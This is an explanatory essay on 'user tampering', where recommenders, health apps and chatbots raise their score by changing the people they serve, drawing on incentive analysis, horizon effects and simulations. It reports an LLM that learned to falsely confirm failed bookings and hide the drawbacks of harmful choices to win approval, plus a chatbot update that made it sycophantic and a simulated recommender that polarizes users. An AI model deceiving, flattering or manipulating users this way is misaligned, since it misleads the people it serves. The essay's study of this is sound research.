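# Adaptive systems that learn to change the person they are optimizing for

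## What is the difference between serving a person and changing them?

User tampering occurs when a learning system scores better by changing the person it serves. If a news feed gets more clicks this year than last, its software may have become better at finding articles that suit its readers, or the articles may have changed those readers into people who click more. The term comes from research on recommender systems, the software that picks which posts, videos or products a person sees. User tampering is also possible in other software that adapts to people based on how they respond, which now includes phone notifications, health apps and chatbots.

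These products all run the same loop, which we call closed-loop personalization. The system observes something about a person, acts, records the person's response, and updates the rule it uses to choose its next action.

A familiar example is the For You feed on X, formerly Twitter, which publishes the feed's code. The feed collects posts from accounts a person follows and from the rest of the platform. A neural network predicts how likely the person is to engage with each post, and a weighted combination of those predictions determines the order. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the feed uses these predictions in place of hand-designed ranking features. Whatever the person then likes, replies to or scrolls past can inform later predictions.

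An exercise app runs the same loop once a day. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, report a trial called PEARL with 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers. For one group, an algorithm chose each day which of six themes of encouragement to send, such as planning or the benefits of walking, and whether to send it at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m. It based these choices on the person's age, survey answers, recent walking and reactions to earlier messages. The tracker counted steps over the next 24 hours, and every week the researchers refitted the algorithm's model to all the data so far, pooled across users.

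The feedback loop is slower with chatbots. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. For an update on April 25, 2025, the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those signals. One person's rating can therefore affect the responses everyone gets after the next update.

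### The vocabulary of the loop

The metric, or reward, is the number the system is trained to increase. In PEARL, it was the fractional change in a person's step count over the 24 hours after a message, compared with their usual count for that kind of day. If someone who usually walks 5,000 steps walks 5,500 after a message, the reward is 0.1. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on observations, such as "after a week of little walking, send a planning message in the morning".

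The user state is everything about a person that determines how they react: preferences, beliefs, moods, habits, and how responsive they still are to messages. The system can't observe most of it. A tracker counts steps, so in its data a person who ignores a message because they have flu looks much like a person who is tired of messages.

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an algorithm finds a policy by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward, and adjusts to collect more reward in total. The horizon is how far ahead that total reaches. Designers often set it with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, weighting a reward *n* steps ahead by γⁿ. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third of its full value. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and an algorithm that values actions this way, given the present context, is a contextual bandit. PEARL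 used a contextual bandit, so each day's choice aimed only at walking in the next 24 hours.

A system that optimizes over a longer horizon may serve a person better, but it also has more opportunity to change them. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, designed the algorithm for a walking app whose users have mildly raised blood pressure. They note that a prompt tends to help at once and hurt later, as people get used to prompts or tired of them, so an algorithm that counts only the immediate gain may send too many. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a recommender cannot addict anyone in a single step. A system that optimizes over many steps, however, could move a person gradually.

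The April 2025 ChatGPT update made the chatbot flatter people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That change may well cure flattery, but it also lengthens the period over which changing the user can increase the system's reward.

### How a score goes up

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represent what a person likes as a list of numbers *u* and an item as another list *x*. The value the person gets from engaging with the item is the product *u*ᵀ*x*, found by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose there are only two topics, politics and gardening, and a person has *u* = (0.2, 0.8). A purely political article, *x* = (1, 0), is worth 0.2 to them, and a purely gardening article, *x*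 = (0, 1), is worth 0.8.

Suppose a person's preferences are 0.2 for politics and 0.8 for gardening, and a feed's score is the product of those preferences and the content it shows. A feed that starts with politics scores 0.2. It can raise its score to 0.8 by switching to gardening, which better matches the person's current preferences, or by showing politics until their preferences become 0.8 for politics and 0.2 for gardening. It can also put a gardening headline on a political article and get the click that a gardening article would have got, which misleads the person without changing their tastes.

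Chatbots have already produced the false impression in the laboratory. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model on approval from simulated users. In one setting a user asks for a booking, the booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the failure. The model learned to reply that the booking had gone through, because admitting the error tended to bring a thumbs-down. In another setting the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and will rate the rest of the conversation higher if they do. There the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. (The researchers call that second set-up unrealistic, since every simulated user enjoys the harmful choice.)

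These routes overlap, because a user's beliefs are part of the user state and a lie about a booking changes them. They are still worth distinguishing, because the lie concerns what the system has done and stops working when the traveller reaches the airport, while a changed taste or habit can keep producing reward.

The metric can't separate the three because it records the response but not the reason for it. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The recommender has identical histories for both, though an article on federal politics will interest only Alice. *Recommended Selves* (2026) traces the general point to the economist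 Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that choices alone do not reveal preferences and that introspection and discussion are also needed. So even a feed that matches a person's clicks perfectly may show them things they would rather not click on.

Engagement metrics don't count changes in a person's preferences over time as good or bad. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system that completely overwrote what somebody wanted would still perform well by such a metric, as long as the person stayed engaged.

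Real data have the same ambiguity. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a 2026 field experiment, studied a platform's campaign to promote a social good, after which engagement rose and stayed up. The campaign might have persuaded people, or it might have prompted behavior that taught the recommender to match them better. Total engagement couldn't distinguish these explanations, so the researchers used other evidence, including how the mix of categories in people's feeds shifted and how the effect varied between users. This evidence suggests that the recommender's adaptation was a mechanism.

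### From a warning to a term

The worry reached a wide audience through *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argued that the way to maximize clicks is to change people's preferences so that they become more predictable, rather than simply to show them what they like to click on. Since people with extreme political views are more predictable, he argued, an algorithm that maximizes clicks will learn to push people towards extremes. He wrote that social media algorithms were already doing this, with grave consequences for democracy.

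Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) state the idea in general form in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. A recommender judged on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. It can do the latter without changing any individual's mind, by driving away unpredictable users. Kasirzadeh and Evans, in work that first circulated in 2021, gave the name "user tampering" to the narrower case in which a recommender influences its users' opinions as part of a policy for maximizing long-term engagement. The concern has since spread to language models that learn individual preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become part of what its user wants.

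Russell's argument runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- Influence: the system changes people. Showing this takes a comparison, ideally a randomized one, between people who use the system and people under some baseline policy, such as random recommendations or no messages. The researcher has to measure the relevant part of the person, for instance their opinions or habits, and not only their clicks.
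- Incentive: training rewards the system for changing people. The evidence lies in the training set-up, meaning what the reward counts, over what horizon, from what data, and whether the system's actions can shift people cheaply enough to be worthwhile. An analyst can often work this out on paper, with no users involved. Nobody has to have intended it.
- Exploitation: the policy that came out of training makes use of the opportunity. This requires looking at the policy itself and asking whether it would choose differently had it been trained in a world where its actions left users unchanged. A simulation can contain both worlds. On a live platform the second one does not exist, so the evidence has to be more indirect.

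None of these claims establishes the next. A feed that picks posts at random influences its readers but has no incentive to do so. A system with an incentive may also fail to act on it, and Krueger and colleagues list too little data, too little capacity, chance, and competition from easier gains as possible reasons. The last seems the most serious doubt about Russell's version, because changing somebody's politics is slow and uncertain, while showing them what they already like brings an immediate reward. A changed population doesn't prove exploitation either, because even short-sighted recommenders can shift their users in systematically undesirable ways. Russell co-wrote the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues, which stated that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice had not yet been measured.

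### Where changing people is the point

Digital health has the most practice at that kind of measurement, because its products exist to change people. A just-in-time adaptive intervention delivers support by phone or wearable, timed to the person's changing condition. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* (Dowling, Rodda and Merkouris, 2023) describes one for people who want to gamble less. Three times a day the app asks about cravings and confidence, and it offers an exercise when the answers suggest vulnerability. The designers specify in advance a proximal outcome (fewer gambling episodes soon afterwards) and a distal one (less severe gambling problems in the long run). A news feed with the same power over its readers' habits would normally have a target only for proximal outcomes.

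Because these researchers set out to change people, they have to show that the change happened and that their system caused it. They typically use micro-randomized trials, which randomize each participant's treatment repeatedly, often hundreds of times. An ordinary control group can also help show how much of a change the system caused. In PEARL, people whose messages came from the learning algorithm went from 5,606 steps a day to 6,282 in the first month, a gain of 676. The control group, which got no messages from the study, gained 390 over the same period. Compared with the control group, the algorithm's effect was about 296 steps a day, less than half of what a before-and-after comparison would suggest.

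By the second month the effect had fallen to 210 steps, and the advantage over messages picked at random was no longer statistically significant. So Lee and colleagues have decent evidence that receiving these messages changed how much people walked, but weaker evidence that the learning added anything lasting, and a chart of rising step counts would not have shown either result.

The same field has rules for protecting the people it experiments on. An ethics board approved the PEARL protocol before the trial began and had to approve later amendments, except those needed to remove an immediate hazard. Participants gave informed consent and could turn the notifications off. Some limits are built into the software so that the algorithm cannot trade them against reward. If a HeartSteps user appears to be driving, based on the phone's sensors, the app sends no suggestion, even if one might have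 led to more steps.

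## How can a learning system gain by changing its user without being told to?

An algorithm that searches for high-scoring sequences of actions may find one that works by changing the user, whatever its designers had in mind.

An app might send one item a day and score a point whenever the user opens it. It can serve something the user already likes, or nudge the user with something they mostly don't want but that gradually changes them. An ordinary user opens a served item with probability 0.3 and a nudge with probability 0.1. After three nudges in a row, the probability of opening a served item rises permanently to 0.6.

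Over H days, an app that always serves gets an average of 0.3H opens. An app that nudges for three days and then serves gets an average of 0.3 opens from the nudges and 0.6(H − 3) from the remaining days.

| Days (H) | Always serve | Nudge for three days, then serve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 9.0 | 16.5 |

Each nudge yields 0.2 fewer opens than serving would, so three nudges lose 0.6. Each later day yields 0.3 more opens than it would have without the nudges, so two such days make up the loss and the plans tie at day five.

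An algorithm can learn the nudging plan without anything like an intent to manipulate. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, keeps an estimate of the total future reward from each action in each situation. With a discount factor of 0.9, a changed user is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 points, and an ordinary user whom the app always serves is worth 3. If the app has just sent two nudges, a third is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5. That makes the second nudge worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.05 and the first about 4.6, which is more than the 3 points from always serving. The value of the changed user passes back, one step at a time, to the unpopular first nudge. With these rewards, nudging is the better plan whenever the discount factor is above about 0.74. If the discount factor is zero, the algorithm compares only the immediate rewards, 0.1 for nudging and 0.3 for serving, so it serves.

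The designers told the algorithm only to get the user to open items. It can learn to change the user's taste without a variable for that taste, as long as it has a record of the last few items it sent and experiments enough to occasionally send three nudges in a row.

Nudging also produces more opens than serving under some fairly unfavorable conditions. If the nudges made four users in ten quit for good, the nudging app would still average 10.0 opens over 30 days, compared with 9 for serving. If the change wore off, the app could nudge again, and repeated nudging would still yield more opens than serving as long as each change lasted more than two days.

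### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to look for such incentives without running the system. The method is to draw a causal influence diagram, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for its reward, and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or diamond means a causal effect, and an arrow into a square means the system can observe something before it decides.

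The app's diagram has a square for the choice of items, a circle for the user's state and a diamond for opens. One arrow runs straight from the items to the opens, because people open things they like. Another path runs from the items to the user's state and then to the opens.

The system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a means of getting reward. For the formal definition, let U be the total reward, o what the system observes before deciding, and X(d) the value that a variable X would take under some alternative decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

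E[U with X set to X(d) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

The left side keeps the system's actual decision but gives X the value it would have had under the other decision. We can apply this to the app by treating the whole 30-day plan as a single decision. The best plan nudges first and gets 16.5 opens. If the app showed the same items but the user stayed as they would have been had it only served, the three nudges would still get 0.3 opens together and the 27 served items would get 0.3 each, for a total of 8.4. The difference of 8.1 opens is the reward that comes through the changed user. Without it, nudging would do slightly worse than only serving, which gets 9.

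Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from a decision, through that variable, to a reward. One of their examples is a recommender whose posts affect a user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks. They suggest that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the recommender could gain by choosing posts that stir strong emotions. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, and the recommender would benefit if it could change them. But it has no control incentive on them because no directed path runs from its decisions to those opinions.

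The diagram only allows for a goal of changing the user. As *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out, a diagram can establish that such a goal is absent but never that it is present. For example, if the nudged user still opened served items with probability 0.3, the arrows would be the same but the app would have no reason to nudge. The diagram also can't rank incentives by strength. If a recommender's posts can affect what people want, and what people want affects clicks, the structure alone can't rule out the incentive. Whether the incentive exists, and how strong it is, depends on numbers such as the probability that a nudged user opens an item.

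*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable. The app has this incentive when the engineers switch it on, before it has learned anything.

### Learnable tampering and exploited tampering

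Kasirzadeh and Evans applied these diagrams to recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. In their version, the system observes a state consisting of recent recommendations and the user's responses. They add a hidden variable, θ, for the interests that this record doesn't capture, such as the interest in politics that separated Alice from Bob.

Designers want the system to earn reward through ordinary good service, in which its recommendations affect the recorded clicks, which affect the reward. But a recommendation can also change the user's later interests, θ, which affect later clicks and therefore the reward. This second path exists even though the system never observes θ.

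Their two definitions give the earlier distinction between incentive and exploitation a precise form:

- User tampering is *learnable* for a recommendation algorithm if and only if the algorithm has an instrumental goal to affect the user's interests at some time step. An instrumental goal needs the path in the diagram and also an influence along it that would raise the expected reward.
- An algorithm *exploits* user tampering if and only if there is at least one state in which its learned policy π chooses a different action from π′. Here π′ is the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on the user's later preferences.

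In the app, tampering is learnable over six days but not over four. Exploitation can be checked by comparing the app with what the same algorithm would learn from users whom nudges never change. It would learn to serve every day, so an app that starts with a nudge in the real world is exploiting the opportunity. An app that never happened to send three nudges in a row during training might serve forever, and tampering would then be learnable but not exploited. Kasirzadeh and Evans also trained a learner on simulated users to see whether it would exploit tampering in practice.

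### Why the reward function is not what changes

The name "user tampering" resembles "reward tampering", a problem for which researchers already had remedies. Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward tampering with a small grid world in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Two floor tiles hold the settings of the reward function, and the agent can flip a setting by standing on its tile. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent does best by changing its reward function so that rocks and diamonds are both worth +1, then collecting everything.

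Kasirzadeh and Evans model recommendation as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function that scores outcomes, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action. The user's reaction decides whether a recommendation scores, but the reward function is a fixed piece of code that gives an open one point on both day 1 and day 30. Nudging the user changes the transition function, for example by raising the probability that a served item leads to an open from 0.3 to 0.6. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore argue that user tampering is tampering with transitions, and that it is a mistake to think of the user as a reward function.

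Everitt, Hutter and colleagues discuss several designs that remove an agent's goal of tampering with its reward, or limit the tampering to harmless forms. One agent evaluates the future by its current reward function, while accounting for the possibility that it may follow a different one later. A direct-learning agent treats the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed, intended reward function. A counterfactual agent uses the reward function that the user's feedback would have produced if the agent had followed some harmless policy.

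The first of these designs would change nothing in the app. The reward function is one point per open on both day 1 and day 30, so 16.5 still beats 9 when day 30 is evaluated by the day 1 function.

Kasirzadeh and Evans give a more general reason why these three designs don't carry over. All three assume uninformativity, which in a recommender would mean that the user's hidden interests don't affect the next state. But the next state includes whether the user clicked, which depends on those interests. A designer could satisfy the assumption only by removing every trace of past success from the state, and then the algorithm could not learn which recommendations work.

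One proposal avoids this objection by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model of the user's original tastes predicts, so the system gains nothing by changing those tastes. Everitt and colleagues suggested this in *Agent Incentives*. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed a more general version in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, where the system gets no reward for effects that come through the user's state. Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that the approach could work in principle, but worry that someone who becomes interested in politics on their own would keep getting a feed chosen for their old tastes.

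### A model in which the person's judgment changes

A fixed reward function is a fair description of the code, but it leaves out how the person regards what is happening to them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this back with what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- a set of states s of the outside world;
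- a set of cognitive states θ, which cover anything in the person that affects how they evaluate events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- a set of actions a;
- a transition function T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), so that an action can change both the world and the person;
- a family of reward functions R(θ; s, a, s′), one for each cognitive state.

Different versions of the same person can therefore value the same event differently. Anyone trying to identify the best policy must first choose which version's evaluation counts at each step.

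The choice that comes most naturally is the person as they are at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective, and for a horizon of H steps it is

U = Σ R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1.

A reinforcement learning recommender that maximizes total clicks does roughly this, since each click reflects the user's frame of mind at the time. Engineers can end up with this objective without deliberately choosing it. If they include θ in the state and write down an ordinary Markov decision process, the most straightforward reading of its objective is the same sum.

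Carroll and colleagues illustrate where this can lead with an imaginary user named Bob. At each step the system can expose him to conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he was or returns him to his natural state. The rewards are as follows.

| Action | As Bob naturally is | As Bob is once influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |
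| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |

Bob starts in his natural state. If the system does nothing for H steps, it receives a total reward of 10H. If it shows him conspiracy theories, it receives a reward of −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. Doing nothing yields more over two steps (20 versus 0), but showing him conspiracy theories yields more over three (100 versus 30). The gap widens with each further step, reaching 2,800 versus 300 over 30 steps.

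Bob's natural self would evaluate those 30 steps of influence at −3,000, and his influenced self would give the same score to 30 steps of being left alone. The real-time objective does not account for this disagreement, because it uses the natural Bob's preferences to evaluate the first step and the influenced Bob's to evaluate the other 29.

One could object that the numbers were chosen to produce the result. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is really so bad, the natural Bob should assign it a penalty far above 100, and a larger one still when many steps remain. Carroll and colleagues answer that this amounts to strategic voting, since the influenced Bob could raise his numbers in response and the two could go on raising them forever. They add that the sum makes sense only if one can add up welfare over time and compare units of satisfaction between different versions of a person, and philosophers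 dispute both assumptions. These replies seem right, but they also mean that the example doesn't prove the system wronged Bob. Carroll and colleagues assign the same numbers to a second story, in which an AI trainer pesters a tired woman until she enjoys exercise, and many readers will judge that case differently.

Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward with seven other objectives. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) discusses the same model and likewise concludes that the right behavior is undetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count.

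### What counts as influence, and when it must pay

Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing and the person's cognitive state develops naturally. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution of cognitive states over time than inaction would. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person.

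Carroll and colleagues define an incentive for influence more broadly than an instrumental control incentive. Suppose a music app's best policy happens to shift its listeners' taste towards jazz, although their taste doesn't affect its score. The app then has no instrumental control incentive, but it does have an incentive for influence, because optimizing the score reliably causes the shift. They chose the wider definition because side effects can also do harm. But applying it requires defining "doing nothing", which is awkward for a feed that must show something.

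Their Theorem 1 gives a condition under which real-time reward is sure to create the incentive. It covers processes with finitely many states and actions, no randomness in the transitions, and two cognitive states, θ₀ at the start and θ₁ after influence. One action in some reachable state turns θ₀ into θ₁, and there is no way back. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from state s and cognitive state θ:

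r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (1/h) · U over the first h steps, as h → ∞.

Let s₀ be the starting state and s′ the state just after the influence. The theorem holds that if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where ε is a positive margin and the maximum runs over all policies π₀ that never influence the person, then for a sufficiently long horizon every policy that maximizes real-time reward influences the person. In words, if the changed person yields more per step than the unchanged person ever could, a long enough horizon makes changing them optimal.

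The proof uses the same reasoning as the app example. Reaching the influence takes a fixed number of steps, so the system gives up only a fixed amount of reward. The advantage afterwards grows by more than ε for every step of the horizon, so it eventually exceeds that amount. The app satisfies the conditions if its reward is the expected number of opens. The influence action is then the third nudge, and the long-run averages are 0.6 and 0.3.

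The theorem doesn't specify how long is long enough, and it doesn't cover real people, who are not deterministic and whose changes are not permanent. It doesn't even cover Bob, because he changes back if the system does nothing. But the theorem's condition is sufficient, not necessary, and both Bob and the app with temporary changes show that a system can gain by influencing a user even when the change doesn't last.

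### Does a short horizon remove the incentive?

A short horizon removes some incentives to influence people but leaves others, including some that a longer horizon would remove. Krueger and colleagues, and Carroll and colleagues in their 2023 paper on manipulation, favored short-sighted systems, while others had found cases in which a system that looks only one step ahead still gains by influencing its user. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two views in the 2024 paper by separating three effects of the horizon.

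A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, as the earlier example of addiction showed. In the app, the change takes three nudges, so a horizon shorter than three days rules it out.

A longer horizon also gives the system more time to make up for what it loses by influencing its user. With a horizon of three or four days, the app could change its user but would lose overall by doing so, while with six days it gains. Bob's system can influence him in a single step but doesn't gain from it until the third.

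The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can reveal losses that a short one misses. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks today but leaves the user disillusioned about everything the system recommends afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that a trusting user opens an honest item with probability 0.3 and a clickbait item with probability 0.5, but opens any item with probability 0.1 after one piece of clickbait. A system that maximizes only the next open picks clickbait. Over 30 days, at one item a day, it gets an average of 0.5 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.4 opens, where honest items would have brought 9, so the short horizon harms the user and also lowers the system's own score.

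Looking one step further ahead fixes this case. Clickbait today and anything tomorrow earns 0.6, while an honest item today and clickbait tomorrow earns 0.8, so the system starts with an honest item. If it makes a new two-day plan every morning, it never sends clickbait. If its training episodes instead end on day 30, the best policy sends 29 honest items and then clickbait on the last day, earning 9.2 in total. So "horizon" can mean how far ahead a system plans each time or how long its training episodes last, and the two can lead to different actions. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and its test of the idea succeeded.

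Read literally, Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition of exploited tampering also covers a system that withholds clickbait to preserve its users' trust. The system would act differently if its choices left users unchanged, because clickbait would then not reduce their trust. The definition detects whether a policy takes account of its effects on people, but someone still has to examine how the policy uses those effects.

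The horizon is hard to use as a safety setting because one system usually has many ways to influence people. Suppose an app can send honest items, clickbait or nudges and makes a new plan every day, and that a nudged user opens clickbait no more often than served items. The app sends clickbait with a horizon of one day, honest items with two to five days, and nudges with six days or more. The safe range of two to five days exists only because of the numbers chosen here. If disillusionment took ten days to show up in the opens, a horizon long enough to reveal the harm of clickbait would also be long enough to make nudging worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues describe the same risk, in which lengthening a recommender's horizon to get rid of clickbait also lets it discover addictive patterns of use.

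Influence can switch between optimal and not optimal more than once as the planning horizon grows. In one case they construct, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but unprofitable from two to five, and optimal from six to 15. It becomes unprofitable again from 16 onwards because the influenced person's reward declines a little with each step. In another, admittedly contrived case, influence is optimal at every odd horizon and at no even one.

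It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. Suppose a company runs 20 versions of a recommender, each optimizing only for the next click, and after a month keeps the version with the most opens. A version that happens to send three nudges early on will tend to win, with about 16.5 opens to 9. The selection among versions has a horizon of 30 days, even though no algorithm in the company optimizes more than one step ahead.

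## Do learning algorithms find this strategy in simulations?

Learning algorithms have found this strategy in several simulations, though in each case researchers had built an environment where changing the user could improve the algorithm's results. One set of experiments by Krueger and colleagues resembles the example of the company that keeps the best of 20 short-sighted recommenders.

Auto-induced distributional shift means any case in which an algorithm's behavior changes the data it later receives, as when a recommender changes its users' tastes or drives some of them away. The shift can also be welcome, as when drivers brake in response to a good collision warning and so change the data the warning system receives.

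An incentive to cause the shift is hidden from a learner if the learner would not pick up the behavior more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Otherwise, it is revealed. This depends on the training method as well as the task, so a new training method can reveal an incentive that was already there.

### Short-sighted learners, long-sighted selection

Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", problems so simple that a learner should act on any incentive its training reveals. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one number removes all the randomness from the other at the next step. A learner that does this gives up accuracy now to make its future task easier.

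The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains the agent half a point immediately and loses it one point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so a properly short-sighted agent should defect. Cooperating would mean giving up immediate reward to improve its own future conditions, much like nudging a user.

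Ordinary short-sighted learners passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, learners often failed both tests, even though the reward and discount factor had not changed. Larger populations are more likely to contain a learner that happens to give up reward now for more later, and the outer loop then copies it.

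Even selection after every step revealed the incentive, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. Suppose five agents all cooperate and earn 0. If one defects, it earns 0.5, and the outer loop copies it over a second agent. At the next step the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5, the lowest score, because it defected on the previous step. The outer loop therefore overwrites the original instead of another cooperator, which stops defection from spreading.

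Q-learning with a discount factor of zero also failed the dilemma in 10 of 30 runs, even without an outer loop. An agent that seldom changes its move mostly sees what cooperation earns after cooperation and what defection earns after defection, which makes cooperation look better than it is. These failures occurred only with a contrived starting point. Without it, Q-learning always learned to defect.

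The same researchers also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article raised readers' interest in that type, and readers who liked what they saw visited more often. A small neural network learned to predict clicks. When the researchers trained 20 of these networks and selected for accuracy every ten steps, accuracy rose sooner than without selection, and both the readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster. Above 60% accuracy, these shifts were also larger with selection than without it at the same accuracy. Below 60%, they were smaller.

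The researchers built this simulation so that readers change under any recommender. The experiment shows that selection can increase the change, but this result held only when the mix of readers could change faster than any one reader's interests.

### A recommender that polarizes its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested a single learner with a long horizon. At each of 30 steps, their recommender sends a user an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and scores a point if the user clicks. The five simulated users start with these click probabilities:

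| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Opposing articles polarize partisans. Each time a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random "polarization factor", and vice versa for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans specify only that the factor averages more than 1. They cap click probabilities at 0.75 so that nobody clicks on everything from their own side, though the formula in their appendix allows 1.0.

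The factor doesn't have to be large. Sending the strong-left user one right-wing article at the start loses 0.3 expected clicks. Left-wing articles in the other 29 steps would bring 11.6 clicks, so an increase of about 2.6% is enough to recover the loss.

The recommender was trained by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999. It counted how many articles it had sent from each of three sources and how many of those the user had clicked, but it had no variable for the user's politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the version of Q-learning that stores its values in a table because it provably converges on the best policy. A deep version, which uses a neural network, might have settled on a harmless policy because it failed to find a better one. The proof requires the state to contain everything relevant, and here the type of user is hidden. However, repeated retraining produced the same strategy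 with small variations.

The trained policy then ran for 10,000 episodes with each user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of an episode on centrist and left-wing articles, and the responses showed whether the user was left-wing or right-wing. In the second quarter it sent mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half it sent mostly left-wing articles and got the extra clicks. With right-wing users it did the reverse.

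The recommender showed the centrist mostly centrist articles throughout. No article changes a centrist's preferences in this simulation, so this user comes closest to the world in Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition of exploitation, where recommendations don't affect preferences. The contrast suggests that the recommender temporarily shows partisans opposing articles because of how those articles affect them, not because of a quirk of training. The three phases also appeared with users who weren't included in training, some of whom had more extreme preferences.

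### What the result depends on

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a crude baseline that recommends at random for ten steps and then sticks to whichever source has done best so far, and found that the two earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because the algorithm kept converging on deliberate polarization even though a policy that didn't rely on it did about as well. The similar rewards also mean that the learned policy gained little from polarizing deliberately.

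The baseline also causes some polarization. Ten random articles include about three from the opposing side, and each of those makes a partisan more partisan. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a recommender would earn if it never polarized anyone.

A bigger question is whether opposing articles polarize real people. The assumption that they do comes from a field experiment, *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018), which paid frequent Twitter users to follow a bot for a month. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from the other political side. Republicans who were offered the payment became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. The estimated shift was 0.60 points for those who could answer every question about the bot's messages. Democrats showed no significant change. The researchers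 couldn't rule out that seeing more politics of any kind caused the shift.

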